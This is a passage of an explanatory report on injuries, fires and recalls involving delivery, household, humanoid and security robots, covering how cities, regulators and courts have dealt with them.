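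Vandalism can also create a hazard for others. If somebody tips a robot over and a blind pedestrian trips on it an hour later, the operator will blame the vandal. The pedestrian could reply that the operator was negligent in leaving the robot there, because people tip robots over often enough for the operator to expect it, and the sensors should have alerted the operator that the robot was on its side.

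### How strong is the operators' safety case?

Operators argue that their robots are slow and light, that people monitor them, and that each delivery replaces a trip by car or moped.

The argument about speed is sound for direct collisions. A moving object's energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. Avride's 68-kilogram robot carries about 77 joules at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour carries about 145,000 joules, nearly 1,900 times as much. A robot at walking pace can still knock over a frail person, who can break a hip in the fall, but it is very unlikely to cause the kind of injuries that cars do.

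That advantage shrinks if robots become heavier and faster. Pennsylvania allows delivery robots to weigh up to 550 pounds (249 kilograms) before cargo and travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. A robot at both limits would have roughly 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, about 47 times as much as Avride's robot at walking pace.

The robot's low energy also did not protect the bus passengers in Tallinn, who fell because their much heavier bus had to stop suddenly. A robot weighing half as much would have caused the same falls. A slow robot may even be more likely to cause such falls, because it spends longer in the road.

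Human monitoring is harder to assess. Starship's website, according to IT之家, describes its robots as 99% autonomous. The figure could be a share of time, distance or trips, but it implies that nobody is steering for most of the journey. A person watching many robots at once cannot watch every crossing closely.

Monitoring works best when a robot's software can detect a problem and request help. A robot stuck on a railway line should be able to do this unless the failure has also disabled its communications, but a robot that mistakes a red light for a green one won't request help because its software hasn't detected the error. In Tallinn, according to Starship, the support team became involved after the collision. A remote operator would have to confirm each signal at busy junctions to catch such an error beforehand, and this would use up some of the labour that the robots are supposed to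 save.

Starship's long record is the best evidence that serious collisions are rare, but its robots' operating conditions are changing. King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reported in June that the company was moving 1,200 robots from more than 60 university campuses into cities. Campuses tend to have slower traffic, and students get used to the robots. Starship's record also includes years of operation in cities such as Tallinn, but a single worldwide total of crossings cannot show how the risk differs between a campus path and a junction at rush hour.

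The claim about replacing car trips can be tested with rough numbers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's figures for 2023 work out at about 75 people injured on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Chicago's robots covered nearly 30,000 miles in 2025. If every one of those miles replaced a mile by car, the expected number of injuries avoided is:

30,000 × 75 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.02

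City driving probably injures more people per mile than the national average, but even three times the national rate would give only about 0.07 injuries. A single injury, such as that of the man who needed stitches after tripping over a robot, would exceed that. To injure fewer people per mile than driving does nationally, robots would have to cause less than one injury per 1.3 million miles.

This comparison is unfair to the robots because road injuries include deaths and permanent disabilities, while stitches are minor. But it also favours them by assuming that every order would otherwise have travelled by car, when some would have gone by bicycle and some customers would have walked to the restaurant or cooked at home. Thirty thousand miles is also far too little to settle the matter. Still, the calculation shows why operators cannot defend the robots just by pointing to the danger of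 cars. They would need to publish their mileage, their injuries and some evidence of what their customers would have done otherwise.

### How cities have responded

In December 2017, when San Francisco still had few delivery robots, its Board of Supervisors limited each company to three and the whole city to nine. It also confined the robots to areas with few pedestrians and required a person to stay nearby. Someone nearby could have pulled the Miami robot off the tracks or stopped the Tallinn robot at the kerb, but requiring an attendant removes most of the commercial reason to use a delivery robot.

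In December 2021, Toronto's council banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes. Disabled residents and their advocates had pressed for the ban. They argued mainly that the robots were an obstruction, and the number of injuries alone would have given the council little reason to act.

Chicago chose a pilot program that lets companies operate delivery robots with the city's permission until May 2027. The council will have to decide whether to extend it, change it or let it lapse. Local politicians have already limited the robots' spread. Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward, refused to let them expand there after surveying residents.

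A ward-by-ward veto responds to residents' feelings about the robots and reduces the number of people exposed to them, but it does not make the remaining robots better at detecting glass or keeping clear of ramps. Permit conditions could address those problems more directly. The city could require operators to keep robots from waiting on dropped kerbs, collect disabled robots within a fixed time, and report obstructions as well as injuries. It could also require them to disclose software changes made after a crash, so that other companies learn of the same hazard.

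## What injuries and fires have household robots caused, and what has been recalled?

Household robots don't need the permits that cities can require for delivery robots. Governments deal with them mainly after they are sold, through recalls, so recall notices are the best public record of what goes wrong. Most of these notices concern batteries and chargers. A few concern moving parts, such as a mower's blades, or a robot's failure to recognise what is in front of it. Battery faults can occur in any cordless appliance, but some hazards are specific to robots, such as pushing an electric heater across an empty room.

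### Vacuums

Japan keeps an unusually detailed record of robot vacuum fires because manufacturers and importers there must report serious product accidents to the government, which publishes them. Many of the fires involve one type of faulty battery. In August 2023, the Japanese arm of Anker, a Chinese electronics company, began recalling robot vacuums sold under its Eufy brand. That October, it expanded the recall to a total of 11,725 vacuums and spare batteries.

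Anker Japan traced the fault to a supplier's factory. The supplier had found bad soldering in a run of battery cells, which its rules required it to scrap. Workers instead took cells apart and reassembled by hand the ones they judged sound. The internal layers shifted in some of the reassembled cells, which could cause a short circuit. This is a manufacturing defect in the legal sense and is unrelated to robotics. Anker also had to recall portable coolers that contained the same cells.

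The Consumer Affairs Agency's official notice of serious product accidents, *消費生活用製品の重大製品事故に係る公表について* (2025), lists 23 fires in recalled Eufy products between April 2023 and September 2025 and adds a new one in Akita prefecture. The 24 fires amount to about 0.2% of the recalled units. Anker Innovations estimated on its English-language page that only 0.07% of the affected batch, or about eight of 11,725 units, might smoke, melt or ignite. That estimate looks too low, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same batteries and investigators had not confirmed the cause of every fire.

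The recall also slowed. Anker had recovered 69.4% of the units by May 2024, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *消費生活用製品の重大製品事故に係る公表について* (2024), and 72.6% by September 2025, an increase of only about 375 units in 16 months. Twelve fires occurred in the year from April 2024, when roughly 3,600 units were still outstanding. If all 12 were in these units, about one in 300 of them caught fire that year. The risk to people still using them is probably higher, since some owners will have thrown theirs away without telling Anker.

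On its English-language page, Anker calls the scheme a "replacement program" and does not use the word "recall". Health Canada (2023) published a formal recall of Eufy batteries with the same overheating problem. It covered 240 units, as North Shore News (2023) reported, and Anker knew of no incidents in Canada. A count of recalls based on searching for the word "recall" will therefore include the small Canadian one but may miss Anker's larger programme.

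Other robot vacuums have caught fire. The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), a public body that investigates product accidents in Japan, publishes weekly lists of the reports it receives. NITE (2024) lists a fire in Fukuoka that began near a robot vacuum bought online, and another involving a recalled Anker model. NITE (2025) lists two more that began while the vacuum was charging, one in Gifu (June list) and one in Tokyo (autumn list). Investigators were still looking for the causes. These fires are part of a wider problem with lithium-ion batteries, which caused 2,140 reported accidents in Japan from 2021 to 2025, according to NITE's *『夏バテ(夏のバッテリー)』にご注意を* (2026). Power banks were the most common source.

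A robot vacuum can start a fire even if its battery is sound. The Tokyo Fire Department's *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！* (2019) describes two cases in which a robot vacuum pushed an electric heater against something flammable. A robot can also turn a heater to face a new direction or drag it by its cord. Robot vacuums normally turn back when they bump into a wall, but a light heater probably slides instead of stopping them. The fire department advised owners to unplug heaters before letting a robot run by itself, which is easy to forget when a timer starts the robot while everyone is out.

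The best-known injury happened in Changwon, South Korea, in February 2015, when a robot vacuum sucked in the hair of its 52-year-old owner as she slept on the floor. She told a broadcaster that she had looked for the power switch but the machine kept going, according to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015). Four firefighters freed her, and she lost some hair. The robot could not tell a sleeping person's hair from dirt, which was a hard problem for a cheap machine in 2015. Stopping the motor when the intake jams is much easier and would have limited the harm.

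Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, initially misidentified the machine as a Roomba, then added an update after iRobot, which makes the Roomba, said the machine was not one of its models. Any incident database that copied the original version would have attributed the accident to iRobot.

### Pool cleaners

Robotic pool cleaners, which use large batteries in water, account for most of the robots in the US recalls described here. In 2023 the Chinese company Aiper recalled about 22,000 Elite Pro cleaners because the battery could overheat and short-circuit if an owner plugged in the charging cord without its adapter. The CPSC lists 17 reports of overheating, including one minor fingertip burn. A plug that fits only the correct adapter would have prevented this mistake, though Aiper could call it misuse.

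In the 2023 recall, Aiper offered owners a free replacement, the Seagull Pro. In March 2025 it recalled about 32,660 of those replacement models because their adapter could overheat. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) lists 19 reports of units melting, smoking or catching fire while charging, five of which involved property damage. Some owners who responded promptly to the 2023 recall may therefore have received a replacement that was also a fire hazard. For the 2025 recall, Aiper offered a third model, the Scuba S1.

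A smaller recall in April 2026 involved about 5,000 cleaners from another Chinese manufacturer, Wybotics. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) lists ten reports from owners of overheating or fire, nine of which involved property damage. That is about one report for every 500 units, compared with about one for every 1,700 for the Seagull Pro. Some of the Wybotics cleaners overheated while not charging, so the usual advice to watch a charging battery would not have been enough.

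Some of these faults lie outside the battery itself. In the UK, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) published a recall of a Zodiac pool cleaner whose plastic battery housing could crack, let in water and cause a fire. OPSS's *Product Recall* (2025) explains that the factory had not allowed the moulded housing enough time to cool, which left it weak enough to crack when the battery was screwed in.

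### Mowers

Robot mowers have blades and often work where children and animals may be present, but the larger US recalls also concern fire. The Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna recalled about 1,400 all-wheel-drive mowers in the United States in February 2022 because their batteries could overheat. The British notice, OPSS's *Husqvarna Robotic Lawnmower*, attributes this to a charging pattern that wore the batteries out unusually fast. Software controlled the charging, so the remedy included a software update.

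The two governments described the incidents differently. OPSS reported five in which mowers caught fire. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) lists five incidents of overheating, only two of which involved fires. These may well be the same five events, in which case adding the two totals would double-count them.

The other electrical recall was for a robotic mower's charging base. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers about 2,700 docking stations whose circuit boards could short-circuit when damp. STIHL had received eight reports of overheating, including two fires.

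In 2008 an importer recalled about 530 LawnBott mowers because the blades kept turning when someone lifted the machine, and because a gap at the side could let a foot slip under the shield. CPSC (2008) lists one injury, minor cuts to a person who had picked up the mower.

The clearest sensing fault is in a British recall of Honda's Miimo mowers. Repeated bumps against obstacles could make the sensor's mounting stick, and the mower might then fail to detect the next obstacle. OPSS's *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower* warns of injury to "vulnerable people in the work area". It gives no count of incidents or units, but its serial-number ranges could cover up to about 16,500 mowers, more than three times the total in the three US mower recalls. Because the fault came from mechanical wear, a mower that passed every test when new could still become dangerous after a few summers.

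Children's injuries are harder to trace to robots. Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Children treated for lawn mower-related injuries in US emergency departments, 1990–2014*, used the hospital sample behind the Consumer Product Safety Commission's injury estimates. They estimated that about 212,000 children needed emergency treatment over those 25 years, or roughly 8,500 a year, and that the injury rate fell by about 60%. The study is a poor guide to robotic mowers because few American households had them, so nearly all of these injuries must have come from ordinary mowers. Many robotic mowers move slowly and use small blades that fold back when they hit something. But they also run when no adult is watching, which is when a small child is least likely to get help quickly.

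In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models of robot mower into dead hedgehogs and examined the damage. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing less than 200 grams. Some models caused severe wounds, while others left no damage. Pivoting blades, front-wheel drive and a protective plate beneath the blades made the mowers safer.

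The hedgehog tests are a better guide to the risk to a hand lying flat on the grass than to a standing toddler, because a mower is more likely to detect the resistance of a toddler's leg than that of a 200-gram animal. The tests also show that the injury depends heavily on blade design, which would help a claimant who had to show that a safer alternative existed. Research groups can repeat such tests with dummies on each new model without waiting for accidents.

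### Self-cleaning litter boxes

A self-cleaning litter box stays in one place, but it uses sensors that detect cats to control when its cleaning mechanism moves. If the sensors miss a cat, the mechanism can trap it.

Carli Jay, an American cat owner, posted a video about the death of her one-year-old cat, Mochi, in an automatic litter box she had bought on Amazon. The cat's head got stuck when a cleaning cycle began overnight, according to Kinship's *A Woman Says an Automatic Litter Box Killed Her Cat*. Jay said she and her two-year-old daughter woke to find the cat hanging from the box, according to Hernandez's *‘There is a reason the Litter Robot is 1K’*. Cole and Marmalade's *Which unsafe self cleaning litter boxes have sadly claimed cats lives* (2024) identifies the brand as Amztoy. It also describes a second owner's report of a dead kitten and a deleted Amazon review by someone who had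 freed a cat just in time.

Nobody appears to have verified these accounts independently, but a demonstration makes them plausible. A reviewer placed a plush cat in a similar box and showed how the opening could close on it, according to *Avoid This Type of Self-Cleaning Litter Box, Which Allegedly Killed a Cat*. The drum turned vertically past a fixed opening, so if the box failed to detect a cat, the animal would be caught between two hard edges. Amazon no longer sells the Amztoy box, though similar designs remained on sale.

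Few such deaths appear in official records. The US commission's governing statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, which appears to exclude pets. American courts generally treat a cat as property and award little more than its market value, so few owners have a reason to sue. But the same opening could trap a toddler's arm, which would fall within the commission's authority.

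### Why fires dominate the notices

The table lists the six US recalls of household robots described above.

| Product and recall date | Units | Hazard | Reported incidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawnBott mowers, April 2008 | About 530 | Blades turn when lifted; foot can reach them | 1, with minor cuts | Repair |
| Husqvarna Automower, February 2022 | About 1,400 | Battery overheats | 5, including 2 fires | Software update; new battery after 1,200 charging cycles |
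| STIHL docking stations, March 2023 | About 2,700 | Short circuit when damp | 8, including 2 fires | Repair at home |
| Aiper Elite Pro, 2023 | About 22,000 | Battery overheats if charged without adapter | 17, including 1 minor burn | Replacement with Seagull Pro |
| Aiper Seagull Pro, March 2025 | About 32,660 | Adapter overheats | 19, including 5 with property damage | Replacement with Scuba S1 |
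| Wybotics S1 and Osprey 700 Max, April 2026 | About 5,000 | Battery overheats | 10, including 9 with property damage | Replacement with Wybot C2 |

Electrical faults account for five of the six recalls and about 99% of the recalled units. Adding the Eufy, Zodiac and Honda cases brings the total to nine separate defects, seven of them electrical. This list of recalls is incomplete, but a few more would probably not reverse the pattern.

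Other consumer products show the same pattern. Fire ranks first among the hazards in recent recalls of all consumer products on the CPSC website, and burns rank second. CPSC's *BISSELL Recalls Multi Reach Hand and Floor Vacuum Cleaners* (2024) covers about 142,000 ordinary cordless vacuums whose batteries can overheat, more than twice as many as the three pool-cleaner recalls combined.

Recall notices probably overstate the share of harm that comes from electrical faults and understate the share from navigation and sensing, though they don't show by how much. A fire brings firefighters and an insurance claim, and leaves a burnt machine that an engineer can examine. When someone trips over a vacuum on the stairs and is bruised, the vacuum still works and she may simply blame herself. Battery faults also tend to require a recall because someone has to replace a physical part, while a manufacturer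 can often correct bad navigation through an update that the owner never notices.

### How a US recall works

A US recall usually begins when the company reports a possible hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If the evidence is unclear, the company can generally investigate for ten working days before the 24-hour reporting deadline applies. The commission's staff then assess the hazard and negotiate the remedy and the wording of the public notice with the company.

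Companies can speed up a recall through a procedure called Fast Track. If a company is ready to start a recall within 20 working days of reporting, agency staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is defective. The Seagull Pro and Husqvarna recalls both used Fast Track. The procedure gets dangerous products out of homes sooner, but an injured owner cannot treat the recall as an official ruling that the product was defective.

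The public normally hears nothing while the company and the commission negotiate, so owners may keep charging a battery that is under discussion. Federal law restricts what the commission can disclose about a named product before the company has had a chance to comment, and it further restricts disclosure of hazard reports that companies submit themselves.

If a seller will not cooperate, the commission can issue a warning on its own. It did this in April 2025 for INSE cordless stick vacuums, which are not robots, sold on Amazon. The commission had received 23 reports of the vacuums overheating, including at least ten fires (CPSC, 2025). One Chinese importer would not agree to an acceptable remedy, and two manufacturers did not respond to the commission. The commission could only tell people to stop using the vacuums and dispose of them as hazardous waste. Owners who had paid about $170 got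 no replacement or refund through the warning.

The commission can also try to compel a recall, but it must first go through an administrative hearing, which can take years. An order is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the country.

### How Europe differs

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, also requires companies to report dangerous products through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. National authorities then share alerts through the Safety Gate system and publish summaries on a public website (European Commission, 2025). Under the regulation, a company that recalls a product must normally let consumers choose between at least two of three remedies (repair, replacement and refund), whereas Aiper offered its American customers only another Aiper robot.

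The regulation also bars recall notices from playing down the risk by calling the recall "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by pointing out that nobody has reported an accident. Most of the US notices above would break that rule because they say "No injuries have been reported". The UK has left the EU and runs its own system, and its Zodiac notice calls the recall a "voluntary safety measure". According to OPSS's *Product Recalls and Alerts*, the UK publishes recalls, modification programmes and other cases that pose a serious or high risk.

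US and European records of a battery fault in another ordinary stick vacuum contain different information. CPSC's *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026), dated 2 July, covers about 3,660 units and lists two US reports and 65 more worldwide. A Safety Gate (2026) alert, dated 3 July, covers what appears to be the same battery and lists barcodes, the risk, the country of origin and the EU law that the product failed to meet. European alerts do not normally include the number of units sold or incidents reported, so they are useful for checking whether a particular machine is affected but poor for estimating how often a fault causes harm.

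### Software repairs without a notice

Husqvarna's robotic mower recalls show that a remote update can be part of a formal recall. The British recall came in October 2021, according to OPSS's *Product Recall*, four months before the American one. Husqvarna updated the American mowers remotely, while ACCC's *Husqvarna Australia Pty Limited — Husqvarna Automower 435X AWD and Automower 535 AWD* told Australian owners to update theirs themselves. A software remedy can therefore still depend on owners hearing about it.

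Most updates involve no notice. Suppose a mower runs over a child's fingers, and its manufacturer responds by making the bump sensor more sensitive across the whole fleet. If the old setting created a substantial risk of injury, the manufacturer must report it to the US commission, even after fixing the fault. But the manufacturer is the first to judge how serious the risk was. It can describe the change as a routine improvement, and outsiders rarely have a copy of the old software to compare with the new.

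Car manufacturers face more demanding rules. Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, even if it can fix the defect with software. In May 2024 an empty Waymo taxi hit a utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo updated its software and maps, and in June it filed a recall covering 672 vehicles. The public filing described the crash, the fault and the remedy, so rival companies could check whether their own cars had the same fault.

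The recall system for self-driving cars also relies on the company to decide what counts as a safety defect, and many updates never become recalls. But for these cars, a federal agency watches closely, has its own crash reports to compare with the company's account, and can open an investigation. Nobody collects comparable reports on robot mowers.

Requiring a notice for every update would send owners too many trivial messages and might discourage manufacturers from making small improvements. A narrower rule, like the disclosure condition a city could put in a delivery robot's permit, would require notice only for changes made after a reported injury or fire. A mower's owner would learn why it had changed, and the family of a child it had hurt earlier would learn that the manufacturer had found something to fix.

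### Makers abroad and makers in bankruptcy

Many household robots come from China, but their owners may still be able to get help. Aiper sold the Seagull Pro through Best Buy, Home Depot, Lowe's and Walmart, which American owners can easily contact and, in many states, sue. Anker's Japanese subsidiary handled the Eufy recall and reported the fires to the government. The INSE owners were worse off because their sellers were beyond the commission's practical reach.

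Online marketplaces may have to fill this gap. In 2024 the commission ruled that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for other sellers, and so had its own recall duties. Amazon has challenged the order in court.

A manufacturer can also run out of money. The American company iRobot filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in December 2025, which lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. The restructuring plan gave ownership to Picea, a Chinese company that made iRobot's robots and had become its main lender. Existing shareholders lost their investment.

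When a robot maker files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it are automatically paused. A plaintiff suing over a kitchen fire then becomes one of many unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with a claim on the company's assets. The plaintiff can ask the court for permission to continue the case and collect from the company's liability insurer, if its policy covers the fire. If another company buys only the assets, the court may let it avoid liability for the old injury claims.

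iRobot's customers were probably in a better position than that. The company said that it would pay its suppliers and other creditors in full, and that its app and product support would continue. A recall after the bankruptcy would still have a functioning company behind it, although one with a new owner.

In 2023, the German company Vorwerk closed its American subsidiary Neato Robotics, which made robot vacuums, and promised to keep the robots' online services running for at least five years. It began shutting them down in 2025. The vacuums could still clean at the press of a button, but their owners could no longer count on an update if someone discovered a dangerous fault.

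## What have humanoid, security and restaurant robots done to bystanders?

Humanoid robots have mostly hurt people who were watching them perform. Nearly all the reported cases come from China, where companies rent humanoids out for shows in shopping centres, parks and museums. According to Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), a research firm valued the country's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026. Operators need no licence, and a former operator told the newspaper that a quick learner can run a common model after an hour or two.

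Fault depends largely on how the robot was being controlled. A humanoid can play back a recorded routine, copy the movements of a person wearing sensors, follow commands from a handset, or generate its own movements with software. If an employee pressed the wrong button, the injured person has an ordinary negligence claim against the employer, but if the software produced the wrong movement, they will probably have to prove a design defect. These modes can also be combined. For example, an operator may press a button to start a kick that the software then carries out by itself.

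### The kick in Xiangyang

The best-documented injury happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. A five-year-old girl on a kindergarten trip was standing in a ring of children around a Unitree humanoid. Her mother, who later watched the museum's footage, said the robot took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised. Its foot hit the girl's upper lip. She needed stitches and lost four milk teeth, two of them during later treatment, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) ranks Unitree first in the world by humanoids shipped.

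The museum said that an employee of its contractor, Anda Chuangzhan, was operating the robot and misjudged the safe distance. Although this describes human error, OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the harm to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", which would lead readers to suspect a software fault that neither the museum nor the family had alleged.

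The museum also said the robot was in rehearsal and not part of a public show, but the mother said the class had come specifically to watch it. The museum's account does little to excuse it, because the museum would still have to explain why small children were standing within reach of the robot during a rehearsal.

The family asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and any investigation report. Nine months later they had received none. They put their total costs, including future treatment, at more than 420,000 yuan, then lowered their demand to 150,000 (roughly $21,000). The contractor offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical bills and called it humanitarian aid, not compensation. Most of the gap was over scar and dental treatment the girl might need years later, and nobody could confidently estimate what that would cost.

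紫牛新闻 published its story on 23 August 2026. Four days later, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026), the contractor said it had settled but would not disclose the terms. Publicity may have influenced the contractor more than evidence did. A lawyer told Yicai that traffic police issue a finding of fault after a car crash, but no neutral body does so when a robot hurts someone. He said the manufacturer would not have to pay unless somebody proved a defect.

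### Routines that keep running

In a video that spread in March 2026, a dancing robot knocks plates and chopsticks off a table at a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California. Many reports wrongly placed the restaurant in nearby San Jose. The American Bazaar reports that three servers had to hold the robot by a strap on its neck, and that they may not have known how to switch it off.

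*Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that an employee said someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. Haidilao said that the routine was a pre-programmed celebration and that staff had moved the robot close to the table at a guest's request, according to *Haidilao Reinstates Dancing Robot After Viral Cupertino Incident* (Particle.news). Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that the restaurant was responsible. A claimant could still ask why the manufacturer let one mistaken command start such a vigorous dance in a dining room.

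Haidilao reported minor spills and no injuries. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) classifies the event as an incident, citing potential burns and blunt-force injuries. The robot returned to service with a slower dance, according to ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026).

A case in Linyi, in Shandong province, gives more reason to suspect the design. In March 2026 four humanoids were performing in a shopping centre behind a cordon, and staff had repeatedly told people to stay back. A boy climbed over, and a robot performing a martial arts sequence hit him with its leg. Someone from the rental company said the robots could not promptly break off a routine once they had received the command. If so, even an alert operator could not have prevented the injury. Children can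 be expected to cross a cordon, though the company could still blame the boy for doing so.

Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot's Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) describes a similar accident on 21 March in Shaanxi, where a Unitree robot's arm hit a boy in the face. The province and the limb differ from those in the other accident, so the two are probably separate.

The elderly spectator in Chengdu was hurt on 3 February 2026, again in a shopping centre. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), reports that a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path and knocked the person down, causing soft-tissue bruising. Witnesses quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator was trying to get out of the robot's way when they collided. The accounts agree on the collision and the hospital visit but do not show why the robot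 left its path. An operator may have steered it wrongly, or it may have drifted as its feet slipped. Neither the manufacturer's name nor the robot's logs became public, so a claimant would have had to start with the show's organiser.

### What video cannot settle

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. The video shows the kick, but not whether somebody had pressed a button to trigger it or it was the next move in the routine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as a likely Unitree G1 and says the cause was not established. The boy was not seriously hurt, though his mother complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026).

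Most likely, the robot performed its kick correctly and the boy was too close. China Newsweek reports that there was no rigid barrier and that many children were watching from nearby. If the report is right, the organiser would be at fault however the robot was controlled.

In another widely shared video, from December 2025, a G1 kicks an engineer in the groin while copying his movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects the coverage. One summary attributes the kick to a delay between the man's movement and the robot's, and another to an error in measuring distance. A delay would explain the video, because the man could have finished his kick and stepped into range before the robot started its own. Accounts of the harm range from no serious injury to a Taiwanese headline implying a ruptured testicle. The engineer was testing the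 robot, so he was not a bystander, and his case is weak evidence about the risk to the public.

The clearest allegation that a humanoid chose its own movement concerns a performance at a university in Xi'an in April 2026, when a robot put its arms around a student. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the student was unhurt. According to News Arena India, a staff member denied that the hug was pre-programmed and blamed a malfunction of the AI program. Some viewers suspected that an operator was controlling the robot. The staff member was relaying what the university understood at the time, and no logs have been made public.

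A 2016 accident gives reason to doubt claims that a robot acted on its own. At a technology fair in Shenzhen, a robot called Little Chubby broke a glass booth, and the glass cut a visitor's ankle. A witness said the robot acted "without any human commands", according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The organisers later said that an operator had pressed the forward button instead of reverse.

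These cases don't give an injury rate because nobody publishes the number of performances, which must be large. Beijing Daily's *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (2026) reports that, according to one rental platform, nearly 1,000 robots appeared in almost 200 of its shows in the first week of October 2026.

### Why the off switch is not enough

A humanoid on two legs falls if an emergency stop cuts its power, because it stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections. An emergency stop makes most other robots safer. A delivery robot without power stays where it is, and brakes hold an industrial arm in place.

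The fall can do real damage. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, gives the G1's weight as about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), and it stands about 1.3 metres tall. As a rough model, treat it as a rigid, uniform rod of mass m and length L that tips over about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, so the energy of the fall is:

E = mgL/2 = 32 × 9.8 × 1.3 / 2 ≈ 204 joules

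The top of the rod lands at √(3gL), or about 6.2 metres per second (22 kilometres per hour). The rod's energy on landing is more than two and a half times that of Avride's much heavier delivery robot at walking pace. A 70-kilogram humanoid 1.8 metres tall would land with about 620 joules. These figures are closer to upper limits, because real robots bend at the knees and a person in the way absorbs only part of the energy. But they assume the robot was standing still when it lost power.

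A woman named He told Beijing Daily that a dancing robot fell on her at a shopping centre in Hunan around September 2026. It walked towards the audience without warning and toppled forward. She shielded her four-year-old daughter, but the robot cut her own nose badly enough that her doctor expected a scar. There was no rigid barrier, and no safety officer stepped in. Pressing a stop button as the robot tipped would not have kept it from landing on her.

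A humanoid robot can also injure people while trying to stay upright. If it stumbles, it may step quickly towards whoever is nearest or swing its arms, and it may keep moving after it falls. The Blaze describes a street performance in February 2026 in which a humanoid fell and flailed as a man, probably its owner, tried to grab it. The robot kicked him in the face and reportedly bloodied his nose.

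Designers can have the robot kneel or sit before the motors switch off, but this takes time and relies on the same sensors and software that may have just failed. A rigid barrier works even when the sensors and software fail, provided it stands farther away than the robot can stumble and fall. Tape does not stop a falling robot, and in Linyi it did not stop a curious child.

### Standards for robots that balance

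The main international safety standard for robots in close contact with the public is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable devices that assist movement, and machines that carry a person. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. The 2014 edition addresses machines that tip over, but it predates the rental of humanoids that can do spinning kicks.

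In 2025 an ISO group began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It is meant for industrial robots, and the people near those are mostly trained workers. ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, so finishing this one before 2028 would be fairly quick, and one for homes and shopping centres may take longer. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a claimant can use one as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

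A draft guide from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety. In August 2026 a development zone in Beijing began a trial scheme for approving commercial robot performances, which requires registered safety officers and monitors the robots. Yicai says fixed venues will have electronic fences to keep robots inside the performance area. Such a fence could help with a robot that wanders, as in Chengdu, but not with one that falls. Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed by the newspaper, recommended rigid barriers for kicks and arm swings, compulsory limits on force and range of movement, and a stop button within easy reach. The limits on force seem especially useful, because they would reduce the harm when an operator misjudges the distance.

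### Security and restaurant robots on wheels

Security and serving robots usually run on wheels and choose their own route, so they can hit someone without an operator making a mistake. In the best-known case, a K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, in July 2016. Knightscope, which made the K5 and rented it out, said it weighed about 300 pounds (136 kilograms).

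The boy's parents said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and ran over his foot. He had swelling and a scrape but no broken bones. Knightscope said its data showed the robot swerving to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into it. The company apologised and called it a "freakish accident", and the shopping centre took its robots out of service during an investigation. The boy's mother also said a guard had told her the same robot had hurt another child days before.

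No lawsuit by the family appears to have become public, and Knightscope kept renting out the K5. New York's police tested a K5 in the Times Square subway station from 2023 to 2024, with an officer beside it. The AI Incident Database lists 27 reports on the Palo Alto collision but only five on the Urumqi kick, perhaps because a robot hurting a child was more novel in 2016.

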